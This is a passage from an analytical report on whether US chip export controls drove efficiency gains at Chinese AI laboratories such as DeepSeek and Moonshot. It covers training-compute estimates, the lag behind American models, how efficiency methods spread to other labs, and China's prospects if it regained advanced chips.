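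V4 also dropped the four-server limit. DeepSeek found that calculation now took longer than communication, so a better schedule could run the two at the same time and remove nearly all the waiting. It calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed can support about 6 trillion operations a second, and advises chipmakers that bandwidth beyond that ratio brings diminishing returns. By that rule, the H800's links inside a server could support about 1,200 trillion operations a second, more than three times what each chip achieved in training V3. The weakness that the October 2022 rule created in those links had mostly stopped mattering. DeepSeek also tested the new schedule on Huawei's chips.

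*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), released in September, describes a model in which half of the layers can skip most of the tokens in a prompt, which nearly halves the compute needed to process the prompt. Several layers also share one cache. The part of the cache that must stay in fast memory takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what V4-Flash needed and about an eightieth of what V3 needed. For a million tokens, that is less than one gigabyte, compared with 70 for V3.

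Training became cheaper as well. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter and each token. This gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{V4-Pro:}\quad & 6\times(49\times10^{9})\times(33\times10^{12})\approx9.7\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}\\
\text{V4.1-Flash:}\quad & 6\times(16\times10^{9})\times(45\times10^{12})\approx4.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.
\end{aligned}$$

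DeepSeek reports that the base versions have comparable knowledge, reasoning and coding ability, so the newer model apparently needed less than half the compute. (V4-Pro's total looks suspiciously close to $10^{25}$, but the rule leaves out attention and post-training, which may well take it over the EU's line.)

The controls more plausibly created a shortage of memory than of arithmetic capacity, since the United States had by then restricted high-bandwidth memory for two years. DeepSeek gives a different reason for reducing memory use. It wants to lower the cost of serving agents, which work on long tasks and reread a great deal of text, and it names computation, storage and bandwidth as the main obstacles. American developers also serve agents, so memory costs would give them the same reason to use less, though perhaps with less urgency.

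### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot instead built a very large model. Its July 2026 announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and the abstract of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the number active for each token as 104 billion. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts at a time, an even smaller share than V3. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes two other changes. One is a form of attention that needs less compute for long texts. The other, "attention residuals", lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all up equally.

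Moonshot says that its changes, including better data, together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier, in July 2025. The previous section's estimates of ordinary algorithmic progress range from about twofold to threefold a year. K3's stated gain is impressive but within that range, so it doesn't suggest that scarcity sped Moonshot up.

K3 also used more compute. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Even if Moonshot used no more tokens for K3, the rule of thumb gives about $10^{25}$ FLOP, more than three times K2's total. Multiplying that increase by the efficiency gain gives about an eightfold increase in effective compute. Efficiency accounts for less than half of that increase on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from getting more chips or running them for longer.

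Z.AI improved its GLM models partly by reusing a base model instead of training a new one. GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the company credits every gain to post-training, as SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* records. Reusing a base model saves scarce compute, but OpenAI, which faced no export controls, probably did the same when it made o1 from GPT-4o. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* cites unnamed insiders who contrast Z.AI's approach with "brute-force scaling". The article is promotion rather than evidence, but it shows that officials had come to take pride in efficiency.

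### The case that controls caused the gains

A week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. Plentiful compute removes the pressure to use it efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers knew they couldn't keep adding more of the best chips, so they worked on training methods instead. Once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have those methods as well as the chips.

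DeepSeek's engineers support part of this, since they attribute some of their design choices to the H800's slow links. Small laboratories also plausibly have more reason to try risky new architectures, because a failed $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP run wastes a tenth as much compute as a failed $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP run. Later writers have broadly accepted the connection. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that technical commentators credited R1's low cost partly to ingenuity under the controls.

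Brookings itself says that China had a robust black market in restricted chips and that companies could use chips in other countries, which weakens the argument that scarcity drove efficiency. The more compute companies obtained in these ways, the less pressure they were under to use it efficiently. Critics can say that the controls leaked badly or that they forced great efficiency, but each claim makes the other less plausible.

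### Other explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that algorithms were improving everywhere. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of a given capability normally falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so he expected a model of its quality to cost three to four times less by then. He also judged DeepSeek's V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, by the equivalent of about a factor of two in compute. By these estimates, it would be normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as Sonnet. Amodei runs a competitor and favours strict controls, so his numbers should be checked.

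| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | $2.1\times10^{25}$ | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US) | June 2024 | $2.7\times10^{25}$ (speculative) | 130 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | $4.0\times10^{24}$ | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated (China) | March 2025 | $3.4\times10^{24}$ | 137 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (China) | July 2025 | $4.8\times10^{24}$ | 145 |
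| gpt-oss-120b (US) | August 2025 | $4.9\times10^{24}$ | 140 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | $6.6\times10^{25}$ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | $4.2\times10^{24}$ | 145 |

Epoch AI estimates that V3 took about an eighth of Sonnet's compute, which matches the saving that Amodei called normal. Part of that saving was his allowance for V3 being a weaker model, which looks too generous because the updated V3 scored higher than Sonnet on Epoch's index. He also described the comparable American models as only seven to ten months older than V3. Over that time, his trend alone explains a two- to threefold saving, which leaves a factor of about three unexplained. The controls might account for it, but so might distillation or an error in the speculative estimate of Sonnet's compute.

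The table also allows a rough comparison with OpenAI, which is not subject to the chip controls. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, with about as much compute as Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B Thinking a month earlier. Alibaba's model scored five or six points higher, though the margins of error overlap. Chinese laboratories seem at least as good as OpenAI at this scale. However, OpenAI had less reason to maximize the performance of gpt-oss, since it designed the model to run cheaply and kept its best models for paying customers.

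DeepSeek also had more hardware than accounts of chip scarcity suggest. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought the chips it used for V3 legally. Brookings mentions claims that the company had more compute than it disclosed, but calls them unsubstantiated. Moonshot's forecast to Reuters implied that it rented at least half its compute abroad. Counting only its chips in China would therefore overstate its efficiency about twofold.

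Chinese laboratories may also have distilled American models. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1.

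Distillation can explain high scores, but training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours took real engineering. Some distillation also involves no foreign model. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to learn from all of them. K3 is harder to judge because Moonshot's 2.5-fold figure includes the effect of better data, and the company doesn't say how much of that data came from other models.

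Finally, DeepSeek was short of chips partly because it was a small company. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, it complains about rivals with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which faced the same controls. It names the French start-up Mistral as being in a similar position.

Lower salaries in China also matter. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about \$350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between \$100,000 and \$200,000 at DeepSeek. A method that saved 10% of V3's training bill would be worth about \$560,000, enough to pay nearly four researchers for a year at \$150,000 each but fewer than two at \$350,000. Hicks's theory of induced innovation would therefore predict more hand-tuned software in China even if chips cost the same in both countries.

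### Whether efficiency can close a tenfold gap

To catch up, compute-poor laboratories need to gain more from efficiency than compute-rich ones do, because a saving that both make leaves the ratio between them unchanged. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI considered three ways compute-poor laboratories might make up the difference.

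One way for a laboratory with less compute to keep up is to invent better methods faster. Scarcity encourages bold experiments, and DeepSeek has produced influential methods such as multi-head latent attention (MLA). But most of a laboratory's compute goes into experiments, which favours laboratories with more compute, and some methods give larger gains in larger runs. Richer laboratories can also pay for the best researchers. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks compute-rich laboratories probably innovate faster.

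A second way is to copy. Within seven months, academics with little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Several laboratories had reasoning models within months of o1's release, and R1 took perhaps a tenth of o1's compute. However, copying also takes time. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, while its rivals kept advancing. MiniMax and Z.AI still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just copy the results.

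Distillation is the most promising of the three because it mainly helps whoever is behind. Epoch AI's evidence is patchy but suggests several-fold savings across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one of the reasons. Small student models lose much of their teacher's ability. The smallest Qwen model distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% on the mathematics contest. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use, and frontier laboratories can withhold their best models. A laboratory still seems to need its own reinforcement learning to build a model that can reason across many kinds of task.

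Epoch AI concludes that these methods narrow a tenfold gap but probably don't close it. The measured lag in capabilities supports this. Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example without a cap. A laboratory seven months behind then has

$$12^{7/12}\approx4.3$$

times less effective compute than the leader. If its actual compute is ten times smaller, efficiency and distillation have made up a factor of about 2.3. A laboratory only four months behind would have made up a factor of about 4.4.

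K3 came out three months after this analysis and did better than the analysis might suggest, but it isn't a clear counterexample. Nobody has published Moonshot's total compute, and because so much of it was rented abroad, the leaders may have had well under ten times as much.

### The lag behind American models

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has been American. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was close to the average in late 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored about 145 between September and December. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 in April, though the difference is within the margin of error.

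The evidence for 2026 is less systematic. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. In July, Moonshot's K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional tasks and second to Claude Fable 5 on another, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Within hours of its release, K3 became the first open model to lead WebDev Arena, where people compare the work of coding models without knowing which is which. But Moonshot admitted that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a noticeable gap in user experience. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash matches closed models on most tests but falls behind on agentic tasks that need expert scientific knowledge.

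All of this is consistent with a lag of about three to seven months, probably shorter for coding and longer for specialised knowledge. Developers choose which tests to report, so their own estimates may understate the lag. Before K3's release, Tang Jie of Z.AI said that the gap with the United States might be widening.

### Where scarcity still binds

Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The export controls aren't necessarily the cause, since a sudden surge in demand can overwhelm any company's servers. But an American company in that position can freely rent or buy the best chips, while Moonshot depends on what it can obtain in China and rent abroad.

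K3's price also suggests that Moonshot was short of chips. R1 was famous for being cheap, whereas Moonshot charged \$3 per million input tokens and \$15 per million output tokens for K3, and did not present it as a discount product. A company without enough chips to serve its customers has little reason to undercut its rivals. K3 is also expensive to run, with nearly three times as many active parameters as V3.

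According to the footnotes to its test results, Moonshot used H20s in two of the tests. One of these tests officially runs on H100s, and for the other Moonshot used a version recalibrated for the weaker chip. Moonshot therefore probably had no H100s to spare, though this is only weak evidence about which chips trained K3.

Chinese laboratories therefore still need chips, despite their efficiency. Efficiency let them train good models, but those models became so popular that the laboratories ran short of compute to serve them.

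### Studies with a comparison group

Nearly all of this evidence comes only from the restricted laboratories. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compare China with the United States around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They count how often developers on the software site GitHub "forked" a project, or made their own copy to work on.

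After these events, forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 a week per project among developers whom the study associates with China, and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The study also uses projects unrelated to language models as a comparison, to rule out a general rise in Chinese activity. It finds that China published more papers on efficiency relative to the United States after the 2022 controls.

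The timing is suggestive, but other things changed as well. The study's window covers five weeks around each event, and DeepSeek released V3 in the fourth week after the controls of December 2024, so a jump in Chinese interest then may have owed more to V3 than to the new rule. The study also infers a developer's country from the time of day they are active. If it uses universal time, as GitHub's records usually do, it counts activity during most of the European working day as Chinese.

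The comparison of papers has a different problem, because it subtracts the number of American efficiency papers from the number of Chinese ones even though Chinese AI research was growing faster in general. If China goes from 100 efficiency papers a quarter to 200 and the United States from 100 to 150, while each country's other AI papers grow at the same rate as its efficiency papers, the gap rises by 50 though neither country has shifted towards efficiency. The share of each country's AI papers that are about efficiency would be a better measure. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations and don't measure whether any model became more efficient.

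A causal estimate would need the algorithmic efficiency of restricted and unrestricted laboratories before and after a rule. If $e$ is its logarithm, the effect is

$$\hat\tau=\left(e^{\text{after}}-e^{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{restricted}}-\left(e^{\text{after}}-e^{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{unrestricted}}.$$

If restricted laboratories became 3 times as efficient while unrestricted ones became 2.5 times as efficient, the controls would account for the extra factor of 1.2, provided both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Mistral would be a better comparison for DeepSeek than OpenAI would, because it is closer in size and budget. Hidden chips and distillation would both make the controls' effect look larger than it is. Open publication would make it look smaller, because unrestricted laboratories can also read DeepSeek's papers.

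Comparing laboratories within China might be more informative, because they face roughly the same salaries, language and government policy. Some had large stocks of chips when a rule tightened and others had few. The licence requirement for the H20 in April 2025 and the November 2026 rule on rentals both affected some companies much more than others. If scarcity drives efficiency, the companies that lost the most compute should improve their algorithms fastest over the following year or two.

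Researchers could also test whether the controls steered invention by comparing the effects of each rule, since each restricted something different. Hanlon took a similar approach with patents for cotton machinery. The first rule slowed the links between chips, the second cut processing power, and the third restricted memory. If the controls steered invention, Chinese work should have turned to each of these in the same order, and American work should not have. DeepSeek's papers fit this pattern, moving from communication in V3 to memory in V4.1. But one company's papers can't settle the question, particularly when agents were making memory scarce for everyone at the same time.

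## How efficiency methods pass to laboratories with more compute

Chinese laboratories publish much of what they learn, and laboratories with far more chips can read it. This leads to another argument against chip export controls. A laboratory short of compute finds a more efficient method, a richer one applies it to ten times as many chips, and the best models end up better than they would have been without the controls. The argument has five premises:

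1. Scarcity leads restricted laboratories to methods that they would otherwise have found later or not at all.
2. The methods reach laboratories with more compute.
3. They still help at the scale and on the chips that those laboratories use.
4. The compute-rich laboratories wouldn't soon have found the same methods, or equally good ones, themselves.
5. The gain is larger than the research that restricted laboratories gave up for lack of chips.

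The record of Chinese laboratories gives only weak support to the claim that scarcity sped up invention. The other premises can be tested separately.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens when everyone can use a better method. An investment of $i$ dollars buys $f_h(i)$ operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

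$$p=f_a\big(f_h(i)\big).$$

If chips get cheaper or algorithms improve, a developer can reach a given performance for less money, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A developer that spends as much as before gets a better model (the performance effect). Training a model to recognise photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over \$1,000 in 2017 and \$5 by 2021. Almost anyone could then afford such a model, but a company that still had \$1,000 to spend could train a better one.

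The largest investors therefore tend to get new capabilities first, followed by mid-sized companies and then individuals. By the time an individual can train a model with a given capability, the largest investors have usually moved on to other capabilities.

Suppose a compute-rich laboratory has 100 units of effective compute and a compute-poor one has 10. The table gives the lag if effective compute grows 12-fold a year at both, as in the earlier example without a cap.

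| Case | Compute-poor | Compute-rich | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 10 | 100 | 10-fold | 11 months |
| Only the compute-poor laboratory gains twofold | 20 | 100 | 5-fold | 8 months |
| Both gain twofold | 20 | 200 | 10-fold | 11 months |
| The gain grows with compute, as $C^{0.2}$ | 20 | 317 | 16-fold | 13 months |
| The gain shrinks with compute, as $C^{-0.2}$ | 20 | 126 | 6-fold | 9 months |

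A laboratory with less compute can narrow the gap while it keeps an efficiency method to itself. If it publishes the method and both laboratories gain equally, the gap returns to tenfold. If the method works better in large runs, publishing it leaves the laboratory with less compute further behind than before the discovery.

The leaders' advantage shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better method now mostly helps developers who haven't reached that level. The advantage can grow in direct competition such as financial trading, where Pilz and colleagues expect a small lead to bring large rewards.

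### Documented adoption outside China

Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that architectural and training methods from Chinese laboratories have become industry standards. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the designs of open models by release date, which lets readers check part of this claim. DeepSeek's memory-saving attention design, MLA, has spread to several countries, as have some newer methods.

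| Model | Released | Chinese method | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | December 2025 | Probably MLA | May 2024 |
| Mistral Small 4 (France) | March 2026 | MLA | May 2024 |
| Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model (India) | March 2026 | MLA | May 2024 |
| Cisco's small security model (US) | July 2026 | GRPO | February 2024 |
| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention | October 2025 |
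| AMD's Instella-MoE (US) | July 2026 | MLA, small experts and load balancing | 2024 |
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | October 2026 | MLA and modified DeepSeek sparse attention | 2024 and late 2025 |
| Apparently Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 (US) | November 2026 | Moonshot's attention residuals | By July 2026 |

GRPO is DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to each question, and training rewards those that score above the group's average. This saves the compute needed for a second model to estimate how good each answer should be.

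Mistral's models come closest to DeepSeek's design. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion and 37 billion. ApX, a third-party specification site, also lists a compressed cache and 61 layers, the same number as V3. ApX isn't very reliable, but Mistral certainly used MLA, DeepSeek's method of compressing the cache, in Small 4 three months later.

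NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* reports that Small 4 can handle three times as many requests per second as Small 3, or finish a request in 40% less time. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) may have contributed little to this, because Mistral's switch to a mixture of experts could explain the whole improvement. Small 3 used all of its 24 billion parameters for every token, while Small 4 uses 6.6 billion, so the arithmetic per token fell 3.6-fold.

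AMD's engineers are unusually open about what they borrowed from DeepSeek. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) credits DeepSeek for the model's attention method, multi-head latent attention (MLA), as well as its small experts and its method of spreading work among them. The model also uses DeepSeek's token vocabulary. But the report gives gains only for AMD's own additions. One of these, a gate on the attention output based on published work by Alibaba researchers, raised the average test score from 49.86 to 50.33. The engineers compared it with ordinary MLA, so the experiment doesn't show how much MLA itself improves the model.

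*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, reports a larger saving. It says the model needs about a quarter of the memory and computation that it would with full attention in every layer. This is roughly as expected, since only one layer in four uses full attention.

Most of these companies don't have much compute. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip did $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, the total was about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, six times as much as V3 used. DeepSeek's methods therefore reached a developer that could apply them to a larger run, but Mistral doesn't lead the field, so this is mostly evidence of the access effect.

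### What the richest laboratories use

Some ideas also seem to have reached companies with far more chips, such as Meta. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a mixture of experts like V3, but Raschka notes that it used two large experts for each token, while V3 used nine small ones. Meta's 816-billion-parameter model of October 2026 routes each token to eight of 256 experts, as V3 does, but lacks V3's extra shared expert. It also has gated attention. Meta may have taken both ideas from Chinese papers, but similar designs were common by then, and the gallery doesn't show where Meta got them.

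None of the open models that Raschka lists from Meta, NVIDIA, Google or Cohere uses MLA, but developers had other ways to save memory. Among three models with about 120 billion parameters, Mistral Small 4 uses MLA and stores about 23 kilobytes for each token of text. A model from the start-up Poolside keeps the whole text in only 12 of its 48 layers, which limits storage to about 49 kilobytes per token in long texts. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super needs only about 8, because most of its layers use Mamba-2, an American design that keeps a summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache. These figures don't measure the quality of the models' answers, and DeepSeek's own tests found that MLA worked better than the usual way of sharing keys and values.

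Closed laboratories disclose too little for a similar check. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, released eight months after V3, used shared keys and values and some layers that attend only to nearby earlier tokens, instead of MLA. OpenAI might have rejected MLA, or it might have kept its best methods out of a model that everyone could inspect. Epoch AI points out that large laboratories still follow the academic literature, so they have surely read DeepSeek's papers, but nobody outside knows how much they used.

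### Whether they would have found the methods anyway

Developers with plenty of compute already had some of the methods that DeepSeek made famous. In November 2023, a year before V3, the American start-up Inflection AI announced that it had trained its closed model Inflection-2 partly in 8-bit arithmetic, using about $10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly three times as much compute as V3. Raschka notes that Microsoft's DeepSpeed-MoE had a shared expert like V3's in 2022. Gloeckle and colleagues, who worked mainly at Meta, published a version of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict more than just the next token, eight months before V3. AMD's engineers cite both their work and DeepSeek's.

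Methods have also passed from unrestricted laboratories to restricted ones. In December 2025, NVIDIA described "latent" experts, which work on a compressed version of each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a form of them the following July. A restricted laboratory's efficiency therefore depends partly on what unrestricted laboratories publish, and some of its own publications build on theirs.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI needed DeepSeek's reinforcement learning methods. OpenAI released o1 four months before DeepSeek released R1, so it didn't need R1 to build a reasoning model. But DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1, and OpenAI has never explained its own method in detail. The richest laboratories are more likely to have lacked MLA, although their choice of other designs suggests that they wouldn't have lost much without it.

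If a compute-rich laboratory would have found a method eventually, publication only moves the gain forward. Suppose scarcity produces methods that raise efficiency by an extra factor $g$ each year, and compute-rich laboratories would have found each of them $d$ years later. Once the process has run for at least $d$ years, their effective compute is higher by a constant factor of

$$g^{\,d}.$$

With $g=1.2$ and a six-month delay, the factor is 1.10. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, this puts the frontier about two weeks ahead of where it would otherwise be. A two-year delay puts it about seven or eight weeks ahead. Only methods that nobody else would ever have found keep adding to the lead. After three years at the same rate, such methods would give a factor of 1.73, or a lead of two to three months.

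These figures leave out the research that the controls prevent. In the earlier example, losing half its chips slowed a laboratory's research by about 29%. If Chinese laboratories would otherwise have published methods worth a factor of 1.5 a year, the slowdown cuts that factor to 1.33. Scarcity would have to make their methods about 12% more valuable each year to make up for this. A boost of 1.2 from scarcity therefore leaves a net gain of only 1.07, worth about five days of progress at the frontier with a six-month delay.

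A large effect would therefore require scarcity to spur invention unusually strongly, or laboratories with more compute to be very slow to find the same methods. There is little evidence for either. A single breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer would change this assessment, but the Transformer came from Google, which was not short of chips.

### Scarcity and openness

The controls might help frontier laboratories even if they don't speed up invention, because they may lead Chinese laboratories to publish more. A company that can't offer the best model can still attract users, staff and investors by giving a good one away. Luong describes the Chinese government's support for openness in AI partly as a latecomer's response to scarce compute, but doesn't settle how much of it is preference. The policy dates back to at least 2017, before the chip controls. Still, OpenAI published far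 less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2, and DeepSeek might have become just as secretive if it had had a hundred thousand of the best chips.

Chinese laboratories could still become more closed. Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, although Baidu had moved towards open ones after R1. Tencent released a 770-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence in August and its successor under the company's own licence in November. A stricter licence does little to stop methods from spreading, because it covers the model and not the ideas in it. Anyone who can download the weights can also work out most of the architecture, but training methods and data are easier to hide. If Chinese laboratories stopped describing them, rivals would have to rely on leaks, staff who change jobs and their own research. Pilz and colleagues think methods already spread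 this way among closed laboratories.

### Different chips and rising demand

A method designed for weak chips may help less on strong ones. DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow links help most when a laboratory's chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. But unrestricted developers also have this problem to some extent. AMD changed the connections between its model's layers so that chips could calculate while exchanging data, which increased training speed by 12.7%. DeepSeek had earlier used its DualPipe schedule for the same purpose.

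Better chips also allow methods that restricted laboratories can't copy. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the peak speed of NVIDIA's GB300 is three times as high for 4-bit arithmetic as for 8-bit. The H800 and H20 have no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA used 4-bit arithmetic to train a model with 550 billion parameters, keeping some sensitive parts at higher precision. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the loss stayed within 0.4% of 16-bit training on average. If 80% of the arithmetic ran three times as fast as in an 8-bit run and the rest ran at the same speed, training would be about 2.1 times as fast. A laboratory limited to older chips would fall further behind by that factor, even though NVIDIA has published the method.

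Cheaper models also bring in more customers, who need chips of their own. Suppose price falls in line with the compute needed for each answer, and let $\varepsilon$ be the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If a method multiplies the compute per answer by $c$, total compute for serving customers changes by a factor of

$$c^{\,1-\varepsilon}.$$

If the method halves the compute per answer and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the laboratory can meet customer demand with 29% fewer chips and use the rest for training. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, it needs 41% more chips to meet demand and has fewer left for training. The performance effect is then smaller at first, but the extra revenue can pay for more chips later. Chinese laboratories would find those chips harder to buy, so the same rise in demand would hold them back for longer.

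### A jump or a steady addition

A compute-rich laboratory that adopted a twofold improvement immediately would make a one-time gain equivalent to a little over three months of progress. In practice, the laboratory has to test the method at its own scale and wait for its next large training run. Mistral Large 3 appeared 19 months after DeepSeek first described MLA, and Large 4 appeared about a year after DeepSeek's sparse attention. The model that appears to be Inkling 2 used attention residuals less than four months after Kimi K3 came out. Adoption may be getting faster, but laboratories will still adopt a method at different times, which spreads out its effect on the frontier.

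Published methods therefore seem to add to progress in a small, steady way. They would cause a jump only if rich laboratories left several of them unused and then applied them together, roughly as OpenAI may have done with its own backlog in 2026. A laboratory that can test a published method within weeks has little reason to let them accumulate. Companies like Mistral and Upstage probably see the larger change, because they can now train much better models with the chips they have.

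## What happens when a restricted country regains advanced chips

The laboratories that invented these methods could also get more out of them with more chips. Their country's regional overhang is how far and how quickly they could improve, and it depends on the inputs that the limit doesn't cover. A country that already has good methods, experienced staff, data, electricity and paying customers can turn new chips into better models fairly quickly, but one without enough electricity can't run the chips.

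### What China has and what it lacks

Chinese laboratories clearly have good methods, since they are only about seven months behind the American frontier with roughly a tenth of the compute. The evidence on their staff and data is less direct. DeepSeek and Moonshot have each completed training runs of around $10^{25}$ FLOP, so they have staff who can manage runs of that size. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as V3, so it isn't obviously short of text. But some of the best training data in China may come from distilling stronger American models, and a laboratory that catches up loses that source.

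Electricity is China's great strength. Yew and Wen (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026) argue that its fast-growing power supply could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (*We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, 2026) report that Inner Mongolia has more wind power than its people and factories can use, and that companies have announced 25 gigawatts of data centres there. The campus they visited finished its first 120 megawatts within a year, at a fifth of the American cost. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, 2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. Other published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15, so this count may be well off.

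Customers are also plentiful. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about \$920,000) on China's unofficial market in October 2026, three times its price a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

Chips are the input that China lacks. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips would fill the buildings. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together are as fast as 81,000 H100s (90% confidence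 interval: 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger.

The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chip output is even larger than the gap between the two sites, and it doesn't depend on how thinly China spreads its chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to sell 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

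Better chips would give China more computing capacity even without new buildings. The computers at Huawei's Horinger site draw 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). If each Nvidia B300 needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the same power could run 85,000 B300s, equal to about 212,000 H100s. Replacing every chip would increase the site's capacity 2.6-fold. A tenfold increase would also require a lot more power and floor space.

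### What a tenfold gain would be worth

Suppose a country's laboratories have a tenth as many chips as the leaders and suddenly get the rest. If effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, an increase by a factor $R$ is worth

$$t=12\times\frac{\ln R}{\ln 12}\ \text{months}$$

of frontier progress. For a tenfold increase, this is about 11 months. The result depends on the growth rate, which is only an assumption. If the frontier grew sixfold a year, the same chips would be worth 15 months, and if it grew 30-fold they would be worth eight.

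A lead in efficiency can make this jump larger. If the country has methods worth a factor of two that it couldn't use on its old chips, its effective compute rises 20-fold, which is worth about 14 months. But its laboratories are probably using most of their best methods already, and those raise effective compute both before and after the jump without making the jump larger. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips and twice its efficiency has a fifth of the leader's effective compute, which puts it about eight months behind. With equal chips, it would have twice the leader's effective compute and be about three months ahead.

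It probably wouldn't get that far ahead, because it would no longer have much stronger models to distil, and American laboratories could adopt its published methods.

### Why the gain would arrive more slowly

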